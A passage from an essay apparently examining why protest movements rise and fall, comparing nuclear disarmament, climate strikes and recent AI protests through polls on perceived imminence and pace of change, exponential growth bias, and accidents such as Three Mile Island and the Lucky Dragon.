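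Hardly anyone was protesting in 1976, although expectations of war were only five points lower than in 1982. But the two polls aren't directly comparable, because the 1976 one asked about major war and the 1982 one about nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske 1986), a psychologist's review of more than fifty studies, reports that between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans since 1946 had believed any major war would be nuclear. On that basis, perhaps 27 to 34 per cent expected a nuclear war in 1976. A rise from there to 48 per cent could have helped the movement of the 1980s, but it can't explain why crowds grew from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands.

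Small changes of wording can also change these figures a lot. In 1976 pollsters asked half the sample about "war" instead of "world war", and 57 per cent of that half expected one. In the 1940s, when pollsters let people answer that there was a fairly good chance of avoiding war, fewer expected a war within 25 to 30 years than normally expected one within ten years.

Polls give a different picture when they ask people to name the country's biggest problems themselves. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined this difference in a 1986 paper in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. A direct question about nuclear war measures how threatening people find it once someone has raised the subject, while an open question shows whether it was already on their minds. Between 1959 and 1965 the share of Americans who named war fell from 64 to 16 per cent, and in a 1969 Gallup poll only 2 per cent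 named nuclear war among the nation's two or three main problems. This drop in salience fits the collapse of American protest after 1963 well. The decline in protest may itself have caused some of the drop, since marches put an issue in the news.

### Why the protests stopped after 1963

The weapons did not become less dangerous. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it. The treaty allowed underground tests, and both superpowers later built more accurate missiles that carried several warheads.

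One popular explanation for the silence was "psychic numbing", which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton took from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima. Lifton argued that people who can't bear a threat deaden their feelings about it. Boyer thinks this explains too little, because numbing should have affected people in 1960 and 1982 as well. Boyer makes the same objection to blaming the influence of the armed forces and weapons companies, which had been powerful since the early 1950s.

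Boyer's own explanations all concern things that changed around 1963. Treaties gave the appearance of progress, and relations with Moscow improved. Tests disappeared from view, and newspapers, novelists and film-makers lost interest. The government and the press promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical marvels. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, popularised the theory of deterrence, which held that huge arsenals would prevent war by making it suicidal. The last explanation is Vietnam, which 63 per cent of respondents in the 1969 Gallup poll named as one of the main problems.

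Only some of these fit the imminence account. The treaties and the theory of deterrence probably made nuclear war seem less likely. Vietnam instead gave the same activists a war to oppose that was already killing people and might kill them too. Students at the University of Wisconsin dropped nuclear disarmament in the autumn of 1963, within weeks of the Senate's vote for the test ban, to organise a rally about Vietnam. In July 1966, disarmament was the ninth item on the agenda of a SANE board meeting that was otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. When student radicals went to organise in poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

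The British movement had the same two peaks, in 1958 to 1960 and 1981 to 1983. *Cycles of protest in the post-war British peace movement* reports that the public largely ignored defence in between. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives much the same reasons for the lull as Boyer, and adds exhaustion after a decade of campaigning. It attributes the revival of the late 1970s to radioactive leaks from nuclear power plants, renewed Cold War tension and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to return to nuclear disarmament.

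Meyer offers a different reason for the cycle. Experts and politicians usually settle nuclear policy among themselves, and no faction needs public support as long as it expects to be heard. When one side is shut out, it appeals to the public, and campaigners who had received little attention suddenly gain allies and an audience. Protest fades once governments seem able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. This would explain why, as *Peace Protest and Policy* describes, American nuclear policy was fairly stable over four decades while protest against it rose and fell sharply.

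Meyer argues that the 1963 treaty calmed people because somebody appeared to be in charge. They lost that reassurance around 1980, when the Senate did not ratify a later arms treaty, SALT II, and talks with Moscow broke down. If so, the present should also be a good time for protest. In the YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in President Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, but large crowds have not appeared. Photographs of a march Meyer describes, to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the summer of 2023, show a couple of dozen people. At the time, the film *Oppenheimer* was filling cinemas and the Doomsday Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight, compared with 17 minutes in 1991.

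### People who expected war and did nothing

The imminence account also implies that people who expect disaster soonest will protest most. Psychologists tested this during the protests of the early 1980s. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, on average, and Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their chances of surviving such a war as poor.

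Fiske compares the average American facing the threat of nuclear war to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend says she is afraid if anyone asks, but she seldom thinks about it and carries on as before. A large majority of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did not write to politicians, give money, join groups or even sign petitions.

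Some evidence suggests that expecting war made people more active. Tyler and McGraw and one other study found that activists thought war more likely than other people did, though a third study found no difference. In other research, people who thought nuclear war both likely and terrible were more inclined to say they would join the campaign against it. But activists differed more clearly from other people in thinking about nuclear war every day, if only for a few minutes, and in believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. Fiske's later article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, identifies the same two traits.

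Tyler and McGraw also studied survivalists, who were building shelters and storing food. Like the activists, they thought nuclear war fairly likely. The activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, and the survivalists believed the opposite. Activists thought governments had created the danger and citizens had a duty to remove it, whereas survivalists blamed historical forces. Expecting war soon can therefore lead some people to protest and others to prepare to survive it.

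In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and dozens of researchers measured its effects. People thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, including people who hadn't watched it, and some rang anti-nuclear groups for information. But the film didn't change how likely they thought war was, what policies they favoured or whether they believed they could do anything, and Congress and the White House didn't receive a surge of letters. Because the film made nuclear war more vivid without making it seem more likely, it is an imperfect test of whether people mobilise when they think catastrophe is near. It does suggest that attention fades quickly if nobody turns it into action.

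### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. Newspapers and campaigners turned the 2030 date into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe, though the IPCC had set no such deadline. It described harm that grows with each fraction of a degree, and estimated that at the current rate warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.

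The "twelve years" slogan came just before the largest climate protests in history. Extinction Rebellion, a British group that launched the same month, blocked roads and bridges in London in April 2019, and on 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. More than a thousand local and national governments had done the same by the end of the year. Thunberg's strike began before the IPCC reported, so the slogan can't have started the movement, but it may have helped the movement spread.

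Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 that setting a climate deadline was dangerous. If 2030 passes without a visible catastrophe, the public may decide that scientists exaggerated. People who think the deadline can no longer be met may give up, and others may favour desperate measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They called on the IPCC to dispute the deadline openly.

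Turnout has also not risen as the 2030 deadline has come closer. Organisers of the school strikes in Germany counted 1.4 million people in September 2019, 620,000 in September 2021, 280,000 in 2022, 250,000 in 2023 and 75,000 in 2024, which was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Meanwhile, the share of Americans at least somewhat worried about global warming stayed close to two-thirds in the Yale and George Mason surveys.

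The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the first part of the fall. The school strikes depended on meeting every Friday, and mass gatherings stopped in March 2020. By the time schools and gatherings were back to normal, many of the organisers had left school. But the pandemic can't explain the drop between 2022 and 2024.

Campaigners in Britain often blame repression for the decline in climate protests. Parliament gave the police new powers over protests in 2022 and 2023, and in July 2024 a judge sent five activists to prison for four or five years for planning to block the motorway around London. These measures may well have frightened people away from illegal protests. But the German school strikes also shrank, even though they were lawful.

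Fatigue fits the steady decline better. Someone who marched in 2019 and saw little change in emissions has less reason to march again. But people can't have been tired of protest in general, because organisers counted about 1.4 million people at German demonstrations against the far right in a single weekend in January 2024. This suggests that other crises drew attention away from climate change, as the Vietnam War had drawn it away from nuclear weapons. After 2021, these crises included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, rising prices and the war in Gaza.

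Governments had meanwhile adopted net zero targets and, in the United States, large subsidies for clean energy. On Meyer's account, these commitments would have reduced turnout even if they fell short. No single explanation covers the whole fall in turnout, but competition from other political causes and apparent progress also fit the decline of the nuclear movement after 1963. A drop in perceived danger does not explain the fall, because people remained worried.

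### How near does extinction seem?

Most people do not think human extinction is near. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. People wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but said the chance would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change how important they thought it was compared with other problems.

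These percentages are probably not firm beliefs. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, cite an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100 was about 15 per cent. That is about three times the other survey's figure for all causes together, though the chance from one cause can't be higher than the total. The two surveys questioned different people in different words, but a contradiction this large suggests that many respondents were picking a number on the spot. The most common answer in the AI survey was about 1 per cent.

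Even the higher figure makes extinction look remote. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, a 15 per cent chance over the whole period means about 2 per cent in the next ten years, and a 5 per cent chance means less than 1 per cent. By comparison, nearly half of Americans think nuclear war is likely within a decade. The small size of the AI marches is therefore weak evidence against the imminence account, because few people think an AI catastrophe is near. The lack of protest against nuclear weapons is much stronger evidence, because tens of millions of people think nuclear war is near.

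Another study gives the account some support, at least on attitudes. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a survey of 1,409 adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. That is far more than Coleman and colleagues' median would suggest, but Billet's team deliberately recruited from several religions, and many believers count a divine judgement as the end of the world. The team asked each person about one global danger, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was close rated the danger as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected God to bring the end were less willing to support such measures. The survey did not ask whether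 people had ever protested.

### Is fear of AI rising or falling?

Surveys seem to disagree about whether people are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, but much of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. In 2023 YouGov showed Britons a list of threats and asked which were most likely to cause human extinction, and 17 per cent chose AI. In the summer of 2024 Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes without showing them a list, and 9 per cent named AI.

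The change of method is a better explanation for the gap between those two figures than a halving of fear of AI in a year. The same comparison would show fear of climate change rising from 38 to 58 per cent and fear of nuclear war falling from 55 to 42. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of, and Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may also worry about looking silly if they bring up killer robots themselves.

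Pollsters who repeated a question got steadier results. Monmouth University found that 44 per cent of Americans worried in 2015 that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 55 per cent did in early 2023. YouGov's figure of 43 per cent for June 2025 was down from 46 per cent in April 2023, a difference small enough to be chance. Fear of extinction from AI thus seems to have risen between 2015 and 2023 and then levelled off until at least the middle of 2025. General dislike of AI kept growing, and the share of Americans who told YouGov they expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 to 40 per cent in the six months to June 2025.

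London's AI protests grew between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in could have alarmed anyone. A rise in fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to have caused the growth, though the crowds were so small that a few energetic organisers could account for the difference.

### Crying wolf

Early warnings may also lead people to ignore later ones, even when the danger has arrived. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument about AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). People have been predicting for seventy years that robots are about to arrive and cause trouble, and Hanson thinks the public has learned to treat anyone who says so as a crank. Enthusiasts for settling space have the same problem.

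Hanson argues that society should wait until AI systems show concrete faults that people can study and fix. He reasons that someone who tried to solve nuclear war in the year 1000 would have wasted the effort, and that resources saved now can do more good later. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied, which weakens the case for waiting but does not remove the worry about credibility.

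Campaigners reply that proof of some dangers comes too late to be useful. Hanson described this argument in the same interview, attributing it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. If AI might suddenly become uncontrollable at a time nobody can predict, people can only prepare beforehand. Even if such a leap is 200 years away on average, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening next year, which is high for an event of that kind. Hanson accepted the logic but thought a sudden leap unlikely, since most technical progress comes in many small steps. Russell Baker made a point similar to the campaigners' in a 1982 newspaper column about nuclear strategists, which Meyer quotes. He wrote that people can lose respect for an economist whose theory puts them out of work, but that there would be little point in revising their opinion of strategists whose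 theories had got everyone blown up.

The history of nuclear protest suggests that false alarms do less lasting damage than Hanson fears. In the 1950s and early 1960s, millions of Americans expected a nuclear war that did not come. Twenty years later the warnings were much the same, and the protests were larger than ever. But a new generation had time to grow up in those two decades, so this offers little reassurance to a campaign whose deadline passes next year.

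How much credibility a campaigner loses when no catastrophe comes depends largely on how they worded the warning. Hanson contrasts an engineer who says a pipe could break and should be fixed with one who says it will break soon, and thinks only the second loses credibility if the pipe holds. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a campaigner is right and that there is no danger at all. If the campaigner puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 90 per cent and none occurs, the listener should then give the campaigner only a 9 per cent chance of having been right. If the campaigner had said 10 per cent, the listener's confidence should have fallen only from 50 to 47 per cent.

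So a modest estimate is much safer for a campaign's reputation. But 10 per cent is well below the 30 per cent at which Coleman and colleagues' respondents said they would put preventing extinction above everything else.

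## Do people mobilise when change seems to be speeding up?

A campaign can avoid the risk of a failed prediction by not giving a date for catastrophe. It can argue that AI or the arms race is moving faster than anyone can manage and should be slowed down. According to the acceleration account, the sense that change is too fast mobilises people, including those who think a catastrophe is distant or unlikely.

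Callum Burns-Curd, whom Transformer interviewed at the February 2026 march in London, partly fits that description. Burns-Curd has a master's degree in computational intelligence and doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but found the speed of AI development alarming. When the reporter asked for a main concern, though, Burns-Curd mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips turns people into them. Worry about speed is often mixed with worry about extinction, which makes the account hard to test.

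### Fast, faster and out of control

"Speeding up" can mean that change is fast, that it is getting faster, or that nobody controls it. A car doing a steady 90 miles an hour is fast, a car pulling away from traffic lights is accelerating even at 20, and a parked car rolling downhill with nobody inside is out of control even at walking pace.

People who mind the speed of change should be content with a slower pace, but those who mind the lack of control might accept rapid change if they trusted whoever was directing it. Acceleration is harder to notice than speed or a lack of control, because people have to compare how much changed in one period with how much changed in the period before.

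The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the best-known theory of why modern life seems to be speeding up. *What Is Social Acceleration?* describes three kinds of acceleration. The first is technical, the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The second is in social change, as jobs, relationships and customs go out of date sooner than they used to. Rosa describes this as a shrinking of the present, the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to the future. The third is in the pace of life, as people pack more into each day. A common illustration of acceleration is that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely four to make 50 million connections.

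According to Rosa, these processes drive one another in a loop. People who feel short of time want faster technology, which changes how they live and work and leaves them hurrying to keep up. Nobody directs this loop, which may be why rapid change so easily feels as if nobody controls it.

The theory supports the acceleration account less well than it first appears to. Rosa concedes that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change, so the claim that it is rising is "not on solid ground". Rosa also reports that people have complained of life speeding up, in repeated waves, since at least the eighteenth century. A feeling that old can't explain why crowds came out in 1982 or 2019 but not in between. It may not even favour protest, since Bart Zantvoort summarises Rosa as blaming acceleration for burnout, depression and failing political institutions, and exhausted people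 who have lost faith in politics are unlikely to march.

### Is fear of AI just fear of change?

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), an essay against a proposed six-month moratorium on AI research, the economist Robin Hanson attributes part of the unease about AI to prejudice against metal minds and part to "simply fear of change". He argues that people's fears grow because they know little about what future AI will be like.

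Hanson expects AI to advance quickly but in small steps. He takes seriously the worry that endless change might take civilisation somewhere nobody would have chosen, and allows that a proposal to stop change, or to set up a central power to control it, may deserve consideration. But he argues that anyone with that worry should have it about technology and society in general, since AI is only the latest example.

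A reader of Hanson's blog post on the same theme, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, replied that this misdescribes the people who are most afraid. The reader said that they and many of their friends generally welcomed new technology, but feared superhuman AI because humans had wiped out many less intelligent species and might suffer the same fate.

Both may be right about different people. The reader belongs to a small circle that had thought about AI for years. Hanson's explanation seems more plausible for someone who has never heard the argument about species and feels that everything is changing too quickly. If so, fear of change should be more common among the general public than among committed campaigners, and it would produce broad but shallow support.

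### What people mean by "too fast"

Polls on the pace of AI are the strongest evidence for the idea that people mobilise when change seems to be speeding up. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure for February, and YouGov (2026) gives a higher one for May. The earliest figure is in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI.

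| Survey of US adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The first column overstates how much opinion has hardened, because the surveys recorded very different numbers of undecided people. Among those who gave a view, about 60 per cent said "too fast" in the 2023 survey, 75 per cent in Pew's and 65 per cent in October's. The last two figures don't suggest that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made many more people object to the pace.

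By August 2023, 72 per cent of voters already preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up, according to a poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), an academic paper on the AIMS survey, found substantial majorities for campaigns and regulations to slow AI, even after allowing for acquiescence bias, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Reminding voters that a slower pace might mean falling behind other countries does not seem to change many minds. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found 8 in 10 voters in favour of careful development when the alternative was moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China.

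Whether speed itself bothers them is less clear. When asked about pace, someone who dislikes AI for any reason can only show it by answering "too fast". The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, worried about AI's effects on children. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections but said the speed "doesn't really bother me".

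If older people are warier of change in general, comparing age groups might have tested Hanson's explanation, but the evidence conflicts. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

Large majorities are also concerned about control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, reported in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is a larger share than said AI was going too fast, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

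People can also feel that AI is moving too fast without expecting anything dramatic from it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that only 28 per cent of respondents expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and that they typically put it more than twenty years away. If Americans think similarly, many of those who say "too fast" are objecting to the AI they already have.

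### Slogans and an experiment

Campaigners evidently think that calls to slow down appeal to people. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race put the idea in their names, and Irreplaceable's walkouts called for an "AI freeze". Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the London marchers in February that they had come with different concerns and "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Transformer found illustrators at the march who were worried about AI copying their work, and other marchers who objected to data centres' water use. They could share the demand to slow down without agreeing on the reasons for it. The slogan is therefore evidence of what organisers thought would unite a crowd, but offers little evidence of why each person came.

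The nuclear movement used the same idea on a far larger scale. In the early 1980s American campaigners asked both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and the huge New York rally of June 1982 supported them. But protest only sometimes followed the actual speed of the arms race. According to declassified government figures, the American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to more than 18,000 in 1960, as the first wave of protest gathered. It peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, when hardly anyone was marching against it. By 1982 it had shrunk to about 23,000, so people can't have been responding to growth in the American stockpile. The Soviet stockpile was still growing, though, and newspapers were full of new missiles and failed talks, so the race may well have seemed to be speeding up.

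An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), comes close to a direct test. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. If rapid progress alarms people, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government action.

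Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but the earlier dates did not raise concern more than the later one. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable.

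That explanation is plausible, since the survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. The experiment also varied the date of a danger, leaving readers to infer that AI was progressing quickly, and it didn't ask whether they would protest. The result still counts against both the acceleration account and the imminence account.

### Why people underestimate growth

People may fail to respond to accelerating change because they can't picture it. In an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, participants saw a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and finally 148 in 1974, growing about 2.7-fold each year. They then estimated the index for 1979. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90 per cent of participants guessed less than half of that.

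This error is called exponential growth bias. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period, and linearly when it adds the same amount. A 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, reports that people realise the series multiplies but use far too small a factor. In earlier experiments they typically perceived less than a fifth of the true growth rate, meaning the exponent. Someone who perceived exactly a fifth would multiply by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, and so would expect a pollution index of about 400 in 1979. The 1978 study found that showing people more of the series did not help.

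The same arithmetic applies to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months, which means they more than triple each year. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour, up from half an hour seven months ago. Someone who expects another half-hour gain every seven months would predict tasks of three and a half hours after 35 months, whereas five doublings would give 32 hours.

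| Months from now | Steady progress | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 21 | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 28 | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| 35 | 3.5 hours | 32 hours |

The same person will still be surprised even if they correct the forecast along the way. If they expect each seven months to bring as much progress as the previous seven, the real gain will be twice what they expected every time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is what this bias would produce.

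The bias therefore makes the acceleration account less useful for predicting what people will forecast, but not for describing how they feel once the change has come. When a campaigner shows an audience a steep curve, the audience will probably underestimate how much progress will follow. Once that progress happens, the same people may feel that it came out of nowhere.

Specialists also disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) re-examined data from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. They argued that the data fit an S-shaped curve, where growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and that the steepest part had already passed. Progress has not slowed since. Still, if researchers with the data can disagree about whether AI is accelerating, most people's sense of it must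 come from something other than the trend.

Presenting growth differently can reduce the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, as they would if land per person were reported instead of population. Even then, only about a quarter of those shown numbers gave the right answer. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted case numbers from charts during the coronavirus pandemic. They badly underestimated growth on charts with an ordinary scale, but came close when each step up the axis multiplied the number of cases.

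Correcting the error can also change what people support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing. This is the best evidence that understanding rapid growth makes people favour strong measures. It may not apply to AI, because people could protect themselves from the virus by staying at home but can't protect themselves from AI by agreeing that it should slow down.

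### Slow dangers and sudden jumps

The climate movement is a problem for any theory that explains mobilisation by the speed of change, because it grew in response to a danger that builds slowly. Warming of about 0.2°C a decade is far smaller than the temperature difference between an ordinary morning and afternoon. Warming has sped up since then, and Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity was heating the planet by 0.27°C a decade, but the German school strikes shrank over the same years.

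People adapt quickly to slow change, so they may hardly notice it. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to see when people remarked on the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted a burst of posts at first, but people soon stopped mentioning them if they came back year after year. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the previous two to eight years. At the current rate, the climate warms by less than 0.15°C in five years, so someone comparing this summer with recent ones will barely notice the difference. Posts remained just as gloomy in tone during extreme temperatures, which suggests that people still found the weather unpleasant after they stopped finding it remarkable.

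In a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) told people about a fictional town. Some saw a graph of its winter temperatures over the decades, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same warming. On a scale of one to ten, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake data rated it at 7.5. Follow-up experiments suggested that a yes-or-no record makes people see a sudden break in a gradual change.

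The warming was equally fast in both versions, so the difference came from whether people thought they saw a jump. The "twelve years" slogan may have worked similarly, by presenting a gradual rise as a threshold that the world would either cross or not. However, rating a fictional town is very different from marching, and the ratings differed by less than one point out of ten.

This result suggests that abrupt change catches people's attention better than rapid change, so it supports the power of accidents more than the acceleration account. It also fits climate protest. The school strikers wanted governments to act faster and AI protesters want companies to slow down, but both groups complain that those in charge are lagging behind the danger. A government that does nothing can fall behind even a slow danger.

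### From "too fast" to the street

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many forecasts of AI's gradual takeover of human affairs wrongly leave out resistance. People act on what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The belief that a technological threshold is near could therefore cause serious conflict before the threshold is reached. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

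Those workers were defending their livelihoods against particular machines, so their revolts are better evidence that people mobilise over harm close to them than over a general sense that change is speeding up. Jedlička's argument about expectations is harder to dismiss, but the public has thought AI is developing too fast for more than three years and has done very little about it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans, or about 170 million adults, held that view. Twelve days after the result came out, Irreplaceable's walkouts drew perhaps 2,500 people on a generous estimate, equivalent to about one in 70,000 of those adults.

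On this evidence, a sense of speed mainly makes people support slowing AI down. Saying so to a pollster takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to backing a particular law or giving up time to protest. The feeling that nobody is in control seems more likely to mobilise people, since Meyer's history of nuclear protest links the revival around 1980 to a loss of confidence that governments were managing the danger. But the same feeling can discourage people from acting. Theusch, the truck driver, could picture self-driving lorries running day and night along the motorway near his home, and told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

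## Do accidents and disasters start movements?

People notice sudden changes more readily than gradual ones, and accidents are among the most sudden. If trigger events like these start movements, protest should rise sharply soon after them.

In 1981, Edward Walsh made the classic case that accidents can start movements, showing that protest around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant rose sharply after the accident there. Such "suddenly imposed grievances" are a problem for McCarthy and Zald's view that grievances are secondary, because the increase in protest came just after a new grievance.

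Walsh also thought earlier organising mattered. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a paper on radioactive waste, quotes Walsh's remark that groups form more readily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". The paper adds that people have more reason to organise after a reactor accident than after an earthquake, because they believe scientists understand man-made hazards and could control them.

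### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island reactor failed on 28 March 1979. Within days, 2,500 people rallied on Boston Common, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Nuclear Fallout*. Less than six weeks after the accident, tens of thousands marched in Washington. The Boston organisers planned their rally only two days ahead, but they belonged to the Clamshell Alliance, which had been fighting a nuclear plant in New Hampshire since 1976.

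Near the reactor, groups founded before and after the accident worked side by side. Three Mile Island Alert's *Press Packet* dates the group to 1977. People Against Nuclear Energy began in Middletown, the nearest town, after the accident. Two women told PBS that they and some of its members then started another group, Concerned Mothers, because no existing group focused on children's health. The Sentinel, a local newspaper, covered a rally where one speaker's group was already challenging the plant's licence in court. Another speaker, Ken Cassidy, a Middletown factory worker with a pregnant wife, complained of having too little information.

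*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four of the local protest groups. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through their friends. In the other two, people relied less on existing networks and allied with others who shared their grievance. The groups still differed in their networks and ideology two years later. So an accident can bring strangers together, but here it did so in only two of the four communities.

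Activists tended to hold anti-nuclear views before the accident and to be more liberal and politically involved than their neighbours, according to a 2021 summary of Walsh and Warland's *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*. Only 5 per cent of residents were undecided about restarting the plant, but few people on either side joined a group, and 98 per cent of those who supported the restart did not.

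Public opinion changed more than participation did. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 60 per cent of Americans supported building nuclear plants before the accident and 30 per cent opposed it, and that immediately afterwards each side had about 45 per cent.

### The *Lucky Dragon*

The *Lucky Dragon* reached port on 14 March 1954, thirteen days after the hydrogen bomb test at Bikini. Newspapers covered the crew's illness two days later, and reports of radioactive tuna followed. Mizukawa and Shimotaka (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, recount that on 9 April the Japanese foreign minister said he would not ask the United States to stop testing. By then people were organising the petition that eventually gathered more than 32 million signatures.

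Accounts differ on how the petition campaign began. *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* (Kulacki, 2020) describes the petitioners as ordinary people who did not belong to an organised movement. *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (Nishimoto, 1995) calls the story of a spontaneous start among Suginami housewives a legend. A month before the housewives' campaign, 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji Market because customers had stopped buying fish. They launched a petition for compensation and a ban on the bombs. Their chairman, Kenichi Sugawara, kept a fish shop in Suginami and had been a labour activist before the war, when that was illegal.

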